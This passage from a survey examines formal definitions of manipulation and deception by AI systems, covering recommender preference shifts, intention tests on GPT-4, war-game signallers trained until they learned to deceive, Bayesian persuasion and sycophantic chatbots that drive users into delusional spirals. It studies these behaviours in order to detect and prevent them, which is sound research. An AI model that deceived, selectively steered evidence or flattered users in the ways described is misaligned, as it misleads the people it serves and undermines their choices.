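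Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, raise a different objection to path-specific objectives and natural preference shifts. Some users like how a recommender changes them, and a causal analysis can't identify those users. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. If a recommender gave him a taste for mushrooms, his preferences would depart from their natural course, and he would approve of the change.

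Ashton and Franklin propose that systems learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences, and ask for consent before showing something likely to change their preferences. Film classification already does part of this by warning viewers about a film's content. The proposal leaves the value judgment to the user, which seems right in the mushroom example. But they admit that a recommender could change the meta-preferences instead.

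A defender of baselines can admit that they involve value choices but argue that these choices are few, visible and open to public decision. Richens and colleagues make part of this argument when they call the freedom to choose an explicit comparison a feature of their definition. A drug trial also has to specify whether it compares a drug with a placebo or with the usual treatment, and this doesn't make the result less useful. A regulator could publish a list of delicate topics and a default feed, hear objections, and revise both. People who disagree about whether it is rational to fear immigration might still agree that a news feed shouldn't profit from changing anyone's mind about it.

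This reply is fairly convincing for a recommender, which has a narrow job and affects a limited number of sensitive topics. It is less convincing for a general-purpose assistant that gives medical advice in one conversation and teaches maths in the next. The assistant's many roles would need different defaults, just as the doctor and the passer-by did. Even if the list of choices were public, it might be too long for anyone to review properly. Farquhar and colleagues say that even the first choice, deciding what is delicate, is a complicated ethical decision.

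Publishing the choices also doesn't help with influence that is supposed to change people. Tutoring, for example, is meant to change how pupils would naturally develop. If a regulator exempted it from the baseline, the exemption would also cover a tutor that taught falsehoods. To prohibit that while still allowing tutors to teach algebra, the regulator would need a further rule about how a tutor may change its pupils' minds, perhaps one against causing false beliefs.

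## Do intention and false belief draw the line?

An auditor applying a rule against causing false beliefs has to know whether a belief is true, which is usually easier than knowing whether someone reasoned well. Several AI researchers have built definitions from false belief or related faults and added a condition about the system, such as that it benefits from the person's response or intends to cause it.

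### Benefit to the system and fault in the person

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, propose a definition for AI systems that act only by producing text. A message is manipulative if a human responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and the response has at least one of these causes:

1. the message bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
2. the human adopted a faulty mental state;
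3. the human was under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not doing what it said.

Behaviour satisfies the list if it fits any one of the main philosophical accounts of manipulation. A benefit condition isn't standard in discussions of human manipulators, because it is often unclear what they gain. The condition is easier to apply to AI systems, since developers know what they trained a system to maximise. Kenton and colleagues include it to separate manipulation from error. The chatbot that learned to imitate dishonest advisers gains nothing from a patient's consent, so under this definition the false survival rate it gives is an error, although the patient is just as badly misled.

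The second cause explicitly requires a normative model, because someone has to specify which mental states are faulty. The first also requires one, unless the person did not deliberate at all. The third is the closest to descriptive. In one of the paper's examples, a system threatens to end the conversation unless the user agrees, and an auditor can see from a transcript whether that happened.

Because any one cause is enough, an auditor could use the third to establish that a system manipulates, and she would not need a theory of good reasoning to do so. But she would have to rule out all three to show that a system does not manipulate. A regulator who wants to catch only flagrant cases may accept that limit. A developer training a system not to manipulate also needs examples of acceptable influence, and would need the normative model to choose them.

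Kenton and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad. It covers graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, a story that plays on the reader's emotions, and a joke that works by briefly making the listener believe something false. They would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it helps people. That is a good reason to use a broad definition to flag behaviour, but a weaker reason to use one to prohibit it.

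The paper also defines deception, adapting a definition from research on animal signals. A system deceives a human when the human registers something *Y* from it, perhaps a silence, and responds in a way that benefits the system. The response must be one that would be appropriate if *Y* meant *X*, and *X* must be false. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive. The definition depends on whether *X* is true, but the word "appropriate" also adds a small standard of reasoning. For a patient who hears "99% survival" and consents to count as deceived, consenting would have to make sense for that patient if the figure were right.

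### Four things to measure

Carroll and colleagues organise the possible definitions around four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An auditor would have to measure each differently.

To assess the system's incentives, she needs to know what its training rewarded. Knowing the objective may not be enough, since manipulation can also come from the training data.

Intent is meant to exclude accidents. A system trying out random behaviour during training might do something covert and harmful that happens to earn a reward. Carroll and colleagues think it would be too lax to call this manipulation if the system doesn't do it consistently. They attribute intent to a system when people can understand its behaviour as the product of reasoning or planning about some objective, and they admit that there is no agreed way to measure this.

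Covertness is hard to measure by asking users. They may be wrong about how a system works, and the question "did it try to change your mind?" may prompt them to say yes. Measuring how well they understand the system isn't much better, because its designers may not fully understand it either. The auditor also has to decide which kind of ignorance makes influence covert. A user may not know how a recommender chooses posts, how a company trained it, or that it is operating at all. If any one of these is enough, nearly everything a recommender does is covert.

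Carroll and colleagues call harm value-laden because it requires distinguishing between harmful, neutral and beneficial changes in a person. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of registered donors, partly because people don't bother to opt out. People who agree on every measured effect of this policy could still disagree about whether it is beneficial manipulation or harms people by overriding their deliberation. Carroll and colleagues expect such judgements to be "politically fraught" when they concern political beliefs.

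There is therefore a case for leaving harm out, as Carroll and colleagues do in their definition. Under this definition, a system manipulates someone if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change that person intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" avoid any claim that the system has a mind. The definition requires few value judgments beyond deciding which kinds of ignorance make an influence covert. But Ward and colleagues object that it's unclear what it means to act as if one were pursuing an incentive, and they try to define intention precisely.

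### What a system intends

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome.

In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, who doesn't care about Sibella. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends Rufus's death. If Sibella alone were going to die anyway, he would still plant it, so her death is a side effect.

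Now suppose that each death is worth 50 to him. He would plant the bomb even if one of the two were sure to die, so the simple idea implies that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by considering outcomes together. Let *a* be the agent's action, *O*(*a*) the outcomes it produces for a set of variables *O*, and *R* a reference set of alternative actions. The agent intends to affect the variables in *O* if

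E[*U*(*a*)] ≤ max over *b* in *R* of E[*U*(*b*, *O*(*a*))],

and no smaller part of *O* meets the condition. In words, once the outcomes in *O* are guaranteed, some alternative becomes at least as good. Guaranteeing one death leaves Louis 50 short of what the bomb would bring him, while guaranteeing both leaves him with nothing to gain from it. He therefore intends both.

Whether an effect counts as intended depends on the reference set, the alternatives with which the action is compared. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both the money and the impression. Compared with another job that pays the same, which everyone expected him to take, he intends only to impress her. In their paper, the reference set can include whatever society regards as the moral choice. An auditor would similarly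 have to make a value choice about whether to compare an adviser's message with silence, a bland answer or a completely frank one.

Ward and colleagues change the last step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, which determines the particular outcome an agent intends. In the original account, this is the best outcome that the agent considers possible. Suppose a recommender would gain most if its user fell asleep with the app running, but it can't make her do so. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the recommender intends her to fall asleep and doesn't intend the ordinary viewing that it causes. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend to cause only what it believes its decision affects.

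They also offer a behavioural test that doesn't require access to a system's goals. The investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. In CoinRun, a simple video game, earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the far right, so getting the coin was not, by itself, the reason for its behaviour. Agents trained on levels where the coin's position varied did adapt.

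The paper then tries the test on GPT-4 in a few exchanges. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, this is evidence that GPT-4 intended him to seek help. In another exchange, GPT-4 was instructed to get a user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

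In a third exchange, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues think the extra sentence may instead have revealed to GPT-4 what the text was about, or changed how it balanced helpfulness against harm. A few exchanges can't establish what GPT-4 generally intended, but this one shows that telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed may also change other things.

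These definitions assume that the system is rational, not the human. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with their main definition if the system makes the best choice however its environment is changed, and departs from its usual policy only when it strictly gains by doing so. They say it is unclear how far language models meet this assumption.

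Intention alone doesn't separate manipulation from honest advice. GPT-4 intended one user to call an ambulance in the same sense as it intended another to say "banana". An adviser who mentions a hospital's infection rate may also intend the patient to go elsewhere. Adding covertness helps with the ambulance and hospital cases, but it would make the banana game manipulative if the user didn't know about the instruction. Few people would want a developer to spend much effort on preventing such a game.

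### Deception in a war game

*Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper by Ward and three co-authors, defines deception in terms of both intention and false belief. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate this definition and apply it to small games, which they model as structural causal games (causal influence diagrams with more than one decision-maker).

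A signaller *S* deceives a target *T* about a proposition if *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision, *T* falsely believes the proposition, and *S* does not believe it. An agent counts as believing a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false.

In the main example, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

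Suppose the target attacks only those who retreat. The payoffs then give the signaller the following utilities.

| Signaller's policy | If strong | If weak | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest (defend only if strong) | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, if the target never attacked | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The two policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its policy alone. The signaller does best by always defending, and the target can't improve on its own policy because nine out of ten defenders are strong.

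When the signaller is weak, all the conditions for deception hold. If someone guaranteed that the target would not attack, the honest policy would bring 3.0 instead of 2.9, so the signaller defends in order to prevent an attack. The target doesn't attack, which is what it would have done if it had observed strength, but it would have attacked if it had observed weakness. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong, and the signaller doesn't share that belief.

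The target makes no reasoning error. It knows that even weak signallers defend, and it correctly puts the chance that the signaller is strong at 90%. Kenton and colleagues' definition would count this as manipulation only if the target's deliberation had been bypassed, or the target had adopted a faulty mental state or was under pressure, whereas this definition only compares the target's belief with the facts. To that extent, it needs a standard of truth but no theory of good reasoning.

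The definition does need a reference policy. The calculation above compares always defending with honesty. If the only alternative were always retreating, the signaller would get just 2.1 from it, even with a guarantee of no attack. This is less than 2.9, so the signaller would not intend to prevent an attack and would not count as deceiving anyone. Honesty is a natural reference policy for judging deception, but the causal model doesn't supply it.

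Sahbane and colleagues trained signallers in this game in three ways. Those trained with no safeguard learned to deceive. Those trained on a path-specific objective, which ignores the signaller's influence on the target's decision, learned the honest policy. So did those trained with "shielding", in which a program checks each new policy for deception and rejects the deceptive ones.

The two safeguards performed differently in a second game. The signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to the target, which bets on the number. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more when the target bets on the next number, counting 0 as the number after 2. Shielding produced the best honest policy, but the path-specific objective left the signaller with nothing to learn, because the signaller can gain only by influencing the target.

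The check allowed honest advice and rejected misleading advice, which is an advantage over judging influence by incentives or baselines. But both games are simple enough to solve by hand. The program tested every possible situation, the target's policy never changed, and shielding had to start from a policy already known to be safe.

### Reading beliefs from behaviour

Inferring beliefs from choices makes the definition testable without examining what goes on inside a system or a person, but it also gives some odd results.

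Suppose the patient who hears the false 99% survival rate would also have accepted the operation at 90%. Her choice then doesn't depend on the false figure. Under the definition, she doesn't believe the figure even if she repeats it to her family, so the adviser hasn't deceived her.

Precautions cause the opposite problem. Suppose an adviser truthfully tells a patient about her hospital's high infection rate, and she leaves. She would also have left if she had observed that she was going to catch an infection there, and she would have stayed if she had observed that she wasn't. Under the definition, she therefore believes that she would have caught one, which is probably false. Suppose also that the adviser mentioned the rate only because a rival hospital pays him. He would have mentioned it whatever he had observed about her, so he doesn't share her belief. He also intended her to leave.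 He therefore meets all the conditions for deceiving her, even though what he told her was true and relevant.

The signaller in the war game has observed that it is weak, but since it defends whatever it observes, it seems to have no belief about its own type. This doesn't change the verdict, because the definition requires only that the signaller not believe the falsehood. But the condition "*S* does not believe it" then covers anyone who would have acted the same way regardless of the truth, which is closer to Klenk's carelessness than to ordinary lying.

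A defender could allow for degrees of belief. The adviser would then deceive the patient only by making her estimate of her chance of infection less accurate. This works when there is a published figure to compare her estimate with. But often there is none for someone of her age and health, so the auditor would have to say what probability her evidence supports. That requires a standard for weighing evidence, which the definition had not needed until now.

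### Does the human have to be rational?

In the war game, the target is a utility maximiser in equilibrium. Real users may be neither maximisers nor in equilibrium with the systems they talk to, so it matters whether the definition depends on these assumptions.

Equilibrium doesn't always determine how the target will respond. The war game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the signaller always retreats and the target attacks only those who defend, so the target again attacks nobody. A weak signaller that retreats is doing exactly what an honest one would do, so there is no deception compared with the honest policy. This equilibrium is rather implausible, since strong signallers have the most reason to defend, but it shows that an auditor needs to know how targets actually respond.

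The conditions for deception refer only to how the target behaves and how it would behave if it observed something else. An auditor could learn this by experiment, subject to ethical limits, by telling some patients the true survival rate and others a false one, then comparing their choices. She wouldn't have to assume that any of them chose well.

Causal games can accommodate such a target. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use "rationality relations", a device from earlier work on these games by Lewis Hammond and others. A rationality relation specifies, for each context *c*, a set *R*(*c*) of policies that an agent might adopt. The context includes everyone else's policies and the way the environment works. The best-response relation is one example. It contains only the policies that maximise expected utility:

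*R*(*c*) = arg max over *s* of E[*U* | *s*, *c*].

The general definition requires only that *R*(*c*) contain at least one policy for every context, so an analyst could fill it in from records of behaviour, despite its name. For example, the rule might be that a patient refuses an operation the first nine times her adviser urges it and accepts the tenth time. The analyst could use this purely descriptive rule to calculate what an adviser gains by nagging.

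Jørgensen and colleagues themselves connect each relation with a conception of rationality and a utility function. But they point out that anything counts as a best-responding agent if its utility function is constant, since every policy is then equally good. They exclude such trivial cases by requiring an agent's behaviour to vary with its context. The patient who gives in on the tenth request passes this test, and she is also a best-responder if we give her a utility function that values peace and quiet highly enough. So modelling her as a utility maximiser doesn't show whether she made a mistake, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest.

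### True statements and open pressure

Definitions based on intention and false belief therefore don't need a normative model of the human, at least where the facts are clear and beliefs don't come in degrees. They are less good at matching what people call manipulation.

Definitions based on intention and false belief cover some harmless influence. A maths tutor may tell a young pupil that you can't take 5 from 3, intending her to leave such sums for later. The pupil then believes something false that the tutor doesn't believe. Kenton and colleagues accept that white lies are deceptive, arguing that AI systems can usually help people without them. Perhaps the tutor could say "we'll come to that next year" instead.

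They also cover some true statements that leave people with false beliefs. Jones, the presidential candidate who quotes Scripture without believing it, never has to say that he is devout. His voters believe it anyway, and would vote differently if they knew he wasn't. Similarly, Bob may believe that Anna has told him everything she knows about abortion that he would consider important. If his decision depends on that belief, her selective argument deceives him. The standard is what would change Bob's mind, so nobody else has to decide which facts about fetal development ought to matter.

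But if Bob expects Anna to argue only one side, he has no false belief about what she has left out, although her choice of facts may still sway him more than it should. Similarly, a patient who hears that an operation has a 90% survival rate and realises that this means 10% mortality believes nothing false. If the wording still persuades her, the definition does not cover her case.

A false-belief condition misses open pressure more completely. A patient whose adviser nags her every day may know the survival rate, what the adviser wants and why. Janice's father may sincerely believe everything he tells her about the dangers of Brazil, and may even be right, while making her feel far guiltier than she should about a holiday.

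## What if the model of rational choice is written into the definition?

Anyone who counts the behaviour of Janice's father as manipulation must be willing to say how guilty she should feel. Most of the definitions so far avoid such judgments or leave them implicit in words like "faulty" and "vulnerability". A developer could instead state a model of rational choice openly and define manipulation as influence that moves people away from it. Decision theorists have already worked out several such models, and critics can examine a published standard more easily than one a classifier has learned from training examples.

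### Manipulation as a gap

Suppose someone receives an influence *m*. Let *E* be all the evidence she then has, and let *u* be a utility function that represents her aims. P(*x* | *m*) is the probability that she chooses *x*, and Q(*x* | *E*, *u*) is the probability that a rational agent with the same evidence and aims would choose it. The gap between them is

gap(*m*) = ½ Σₓ |P(*x* | *m*) − Q(*x* | *E*, *u*)|.

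P gives the probabilities of a person's choices under a descriptive model of her, and Q gives the probabilities of a rational agent's choices under a normative model. The gap between P and Q is 0 when she chooses exactly as the rational agent would, and 1 when she never makes a choice that the agent might make. For example, if the rational agent would accept an operation because it best serves a patient's aims, and there is a 70% chance that the patient accepts it, the gap is 0.3.

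Real people seldom have a gap of 0. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) argues that if most people decide by intuition, desire and feeling anyway, interference with their rationality is a difficult criterion to use. A definition that counted every positive gap would blame an adviser for mistakes that his patient would have made without him. It seems better to count only increases,

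Δ(*m*) = gap(*m*) − gap(no influence),

and to call *m* manipulative when Δ(*m*) is positive. Someone still has to choose what "no influence" means, as with any baseline.

Armstrong and Mindermann put their own suggestion about manipulation into a similar formula, which compares the AI system's action with the best one open to it:

regret(*a*) = max over *b* of *V*(*b*) − *V*(*a*).

Here *V*(*a*) is the value a person can expect after action *a*, judged by her own reward function and given how she will actually behave. The system "overrides" her wants when its action leads to high regret. This measure has no natural zero, so a system that fails to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding her wants.

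Counting only increases avoids that result but leaves a related problem, because Δ is lowest for systems that make people choose more rationally, by whatever means. If a subliminal message got a patient to accept an operation that suited her aims, Δ would be negative. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot acting only to satisfy an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her, and that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination.

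Researchers have measured something like this gap in language models, though not in people. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for the probability of an outcome given some evidence, then asks again after adding an unnamed person's opinion or the user's own. Its descriptive metric measures how far the answer moves, and its normative metric measures whether the answer ends up further from the probability that Bayes's rule prescribes. The two can differ because an opinion may itself be evidence, so a model that moves towards the user's view is not necessarily making a mistake.

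### A perfect judge and a clever prosecutor

A well-known example from economics shows how much an influencer can achieve without opening any gap. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of error. She convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she then does what the prosecutor wants.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

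The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. He must by law report the full result honestly. Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are as follows.

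| Result of investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She handles the evidence perfectly, so both her gap and Δ are zero. A disclosure test wouldn't detect manipulation either, because she already knows his methods and purpose.

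She also gains nothing from the investigation. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she is right in 30 convictions and 40 acquittals, which is also 70.

Bayes's rule requires only that the receiver's beliefs average to her starting point, and here they do, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can produce any spread of beliefs with the right average by choosing a suitable investigation. The sender is sure to gain if the receiver would not do what he wants by default and a small change in her beliefs would not change her action. Many yes-or-no decisions meet these conditions, including whether to have an operation.

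Whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge is debatable. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the sender as intending to manipulate the receiver's action for his own benefit. But the prosecutor reports honestly, the judge understands the situation, and one could blame the legal system for letting him choose the tests. Someone who thinks that manipulation must damage reasoning should probably accept the result of zero. An AI assistant that decides which sources to search before giving an honest summary is in much the same position as the prosecutor, and a developer who worried about that would need a rule about how the assistant gathers evidence.

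The gap definition does worse on the falsehood. An adviser whom a patient has good reason to trust tells her that the survival rate is 99%. A rational agent with the same evidence, including his testimony, would also believe him, so the gap is zero. The nagging may also leave no gap, if the patient values peace and quiet so much that accepting is her best option. For a patient who otherwise reasons well, the disputed framing is the only one of the five test cases that could count as manipulation.

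### Comparing messages instead of reasoners

One fix is to compare the patient with a rational agent who knows the truth, rather than one who has heard the same lie. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) takes a similar approach without requiring the receiver to reason badly. He defines lying by a statement's accepted meaning and the speaker's beliefs, so an investigator can identify a lie without knowing how anyone will interpret it. Deception requires a model of how the receiver interprets messages, and damage also depends on what she does as a result.

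A message *m* is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message *n* that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Let μ(· | *m*) be her beliefs after hearing *m*. The condition is that

μ(· | *m*) = *p* μ(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ,

where *p* is less than 1, ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the truth no chance at all, and *n* leaves the truth some chance. Her beliefs after *m* are then a diluted version of the beliefs that *n* would have given her.

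One of Sobel's examples has the same pattern as the prosecutor's investigation. A sender always sends message B in state 1, and in state 0 he sometimes sends B and sometimes A. The receiver knows this and updates her beliefs correctly. Sending B in state 0 is still deceptive, because A would have revealed the state. If the prosecutor could choose his report freely after learning the facts, and the judge's beliefs after each report stayed the same, he would deceive her whenever he reported an innocent defendant as guilty. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model he has no such choice, because he chooses the investigation in advance and must report its result.

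*Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) does require the victim's reasoning to be limited. It defines deception as choosing actions to induce erroneous inferences and take advantage of them. Its players know only how others react on average across groups of situations, and they adopt the simplest theory that fits that knowledge. The same trick might fail against a player who knew her opponent's behavior in more detail. Game theorists therefore disagree, as philosophers do, about whether the victim has to make a mistake.

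Sobel's definition needs a descriptive model of the receiver and a standard of truth, but no theory of how she ought to reason. But it is very broad, because telling part of the truth is deceptive whenever the sender could have told the whole truth and been believed. An adviser who mentions a hospital's infection rate but omits something else he knows about the hospital could easily meet this condition.

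Sobel considers using the receiver's prior beliefs as the baseline instead, so that a partial disclosure that left her better informed than before would not count as deceptive. He rejects this because a message could then count as deceptive without changing her beliefs, and because a sender might sometimes be unable to avoid deceiving her.

Banning every damaging message could also hurt the people the ban is meant to protect. In a standard model that Sobel discusses, a biased adviser's messages sometimes lead the receiver to a worse decision than another message would have, but on average she is still better off listening to him than hearing nothing useful.

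### True evidence that leads to a worse choice

In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine without knowing how much each pays on average. Suppose she is too optimistic about both arms and always pulls the one she currently expects to pay more. An informer then shows her a long, accurate record of what arm 2 pays, and nothing about arm 1.

| | Her initial estimate | True average | Her estimate after the record |
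|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Arm 2 | 2 | 2/3 | about 2/3 |

At first she pulls arm 2, which is the better one. After seeing the record she switches to arm 1, because she expects 1 per pull from it and only 2/3 from arm 2. She now receives 1/2 per pull on average instead of 2/3, a loss of 1/6. If her uncertainty about each arm is as large as the variation in a single pull, four typical results from arm 2 are enough to lower her estimate of it to about 0.93 and make her switch.

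One of her beliefs has become much more accurate, and none has become less accurate. For a single pull, she does what a rational agent with her evidence would do, so the gap is zero. But if the informer knew about both arms and showed her the record to steer her away from the better one, it seems natural to say he manipulated her.

The infection rate case could work the same way. A patient may think too highly of two hospitals. When she learns the accurate infection rate at one, she chooses the other, which is worse, and an adviser who works for the worse hospital might be counting on that.

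Measuring her actual winnings would detect the loss. However, an informer who knew only about arm 2 and shared the record to be helpful would have caused the same loss. The two informers differ in what they knew and wanted, and neither the gap nor her winnings reflects that difference.

In the slot machine case the damage doesn't last, because under the same assumption about uncertainty, three typical pulls of arm 1 lower the chooser's estimate of it to 0.625, and she goes back to arm 2. A patient, however, has few chances to learn from a bad choice of hospital. The chooser might also have protected herself by asking why the informer showed her only one arm, but whether a rational agent would have asked depends on what that agent knows about the informer.

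### What counts as the same evidence?

The formula gives the rational agent the same evidence as the person, which is harder than it sounds. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) models a persuader who changes what people remember rather than what they learn. For example, an advertisement might remind people of their good experiences with a product but not their bad ones. The consumer in the model knows how likely he is to recall each kind of experience and uses Bayes's rule to correct for it.

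In the simplest case, he has had one experience of the product. Suppose good products give good experiences 80% of the time, bad products do so 20% of the time, and he begins with no view either way. He has a 50% chance of recalling the experience without the advertisement. With it, the chance is 90% if the experience was good and 10% if it was bad. Leung's formulas give these results.

| He recalls | Chance without advert | Belief that the product is good | Chance with advert | Belief that the product is good |
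|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good experience | 25% | 80% | 45% | 80% |
| A bad experience | 25% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 26% |

The advertisement lowers his confidence when he recalls nothing, because he reasons that a good experience would probably have come to mind. His average belief is 50% with or without the advertisement. But if he buys only when he is at least 75% confident, the advertisement raises his chance of buying from 25% to 45%.

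Leung shows that the effect can be much worse for people who have many memories and don't know how many they have forgotten. If the persuader shifts their recall strongly enough, these people can become nearly certain of something false. There is no gap between their beliefs and those of a rational agent who has only the memories they recall, but the gap can be close to 1 if the agent has all their stored memories. The definition has to specify whether a person's evidence is the memories they recall or all the memories they have stored.

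Chatbots raise a similar problem. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model a user who talks at length with a chatbot that tends to validate what she says. Even if she updates her beliefs perfectly, she can become very confident of something outlandish. Neither preventing the chatbot from making false claims nor telling her that it may be sycophantic removes the effect. These results show that good reasoning is not a complete defence, but they come from a model and simulated conversations, so they don't measure how often real users are affected.

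*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes one way this can happen. A sycophantic system draws examples from what the user's hypothesis predicts rather than from the world, and the user treats each example as independent evidence.

For instance, suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a food is making her ill. A chatbot finds five supporting cases, each of which would be twice as likely to turn up in an unbiased search if she were right. If she treats the search as unbiased, her odds rise to 2⁵, or 32 to 1, and she is about 97% sure. But if the chatbot would have found five supporting cases whether or not she was right, they are not evidence either way, and she should still be at 50%.

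Her gap is zero if the rational agent shares her belief that the search was unbiased, but it may be very large if the agent knows how the chatbot works. A compromise would be to give the agent beliefs about chatbots that are reasonable for someone in her position. Developers would then have to decide how suspicious an ordinary user should be of their own products.

### Three kinds of rational patient

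The definition also depends on which theory of rationality supplies Q, as the survival framing shows. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 50 would accept the operation whichever figure they heard, 30 would refuse either way, and 20 would accept only if the adviser said "90% survival".

A full Bayesian maximises expected utility and draws every inference that her evidence supports. If the two wordings carry the same information, she makes the same choice after either, so the 20 patients must be making a mistake under one of them, but their inconsistency does not show which. If the operation suits the aims of all 20, the mistake occurs under the mortality wording, and an adviser who uses the survival wording helps them. If it suits none of them, the mistake occurs under the survival wording, and the same adviser manipulates them.

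The two wordings may carry different information, however. Suppose advisers say "survival" for 80% of the operations they privately favour and 40% of the others. A patient who thought it 50% likely that her adviser favoured the operation should become 67% confident of it when he says "survival". A Bayesian who respects his judgement ought to respond to the wording. An adviser who is paid for each operation could always say "survival" and benefit from what other advisers usually mean by it. If his patient has no reason to suspect this, she makes no mistake, and the gap is zero again.

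Theories of bounded rationality set a standard that people with limited time and knowledge can meet. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that relying on recognition is rational when recognition correlates with what one wants to know. It concludes that influence need not be manipulative just because it triggers such a shortcut. A patient might follow the rule "accept if the doctor sounds positive". If that rule generally serves patients well, she has acted rationally and the survival wording is harmless.

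The verdict then depends on which group of advisers "generally" covers. The rule may work well for advice from family doctors and badly for advice from chatbots that clinics have trained to sell operations. Someone has to decide which group the patient's adviser belongs to, and whether the patient could have been expected to know.

A resource-rational person takes the effort of thinking into account. From the procedures *h* that she could use to make up her mind, she chooses the one that maximises

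E[*u*(*h*)] − cost(*h*).

Translating "90% survival" into "10% mortality" and reconsidering takes a little effort, *c*. If this would change one patient in five's decision, and each changed decision would be better by an average of *L*, it is worth doing when 0.2*L* > *c*. That is probably true for a serious operation but probably not for a yoghurt labelled "90% fat-free", so by this standard the same kind of wording could be manipulative in a hospital but acceptable in a supermarket.

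| Standard | A patient who accepts only on hearing "survival" | When the wording is manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | makes a mistake under one wording, if both carry the same information | if the operation doesn't suit her aims |
| Bounded | follows a simple rule | if the rule generally works badly in her situation |
| Resource-rational | saves herself some effort | if reconsidering was worth the effort and would have led her to refuse |

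The resource-rational standard seems the most realistic of the three, but under it, exploiting someone's exhaustion may not count as manipulation. Thinking takes a lot of effort for a patient in pain who hasn't slept. If *c* is high enough, accepting the adviser's wording is her best policy, and by this standard he doesn't manipulate her by relying on it. An influencer can also raise *c* himself. Barnhill's member of Congress confuses his listeners with acronyms, and they may be using their limited attention sensibly when they look only at his chart. A developer could get better verdicts by fixing *c* at the level of someone who is rested and unconfused, but that would also be a judgement about the conditions in which people ought to make decisions.

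Armstrong and Mindermann also say that, in theory, one could reinterpret many biases as the best use of limited computation in some ancestral environment. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and it assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

### Can people's behaviour supply the standard?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function *R* fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner *p*. Their proof uses a planner that ignores *R* and always produces the observed behaviour. This theorem is the main obstacle for a developer who wants to learn people's aims, and how well they reason, from records of what they do instead of choosing a standard.

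There are three extreme ways to interpret a patient who accepts an operation when she hears the survival rate but refuses it when she hears the mortality rate.

| What she wants | How she plans | Her mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she does: to accept after one wording and refuse after the other | Always takes the most rewarding action | None |
| Nothing | Acts as she does whatever the reward | None |
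| The opposite of what she does | Always takes the least rewarding action | Every choice |

On none of these interpretations could an influence make her choices worse.

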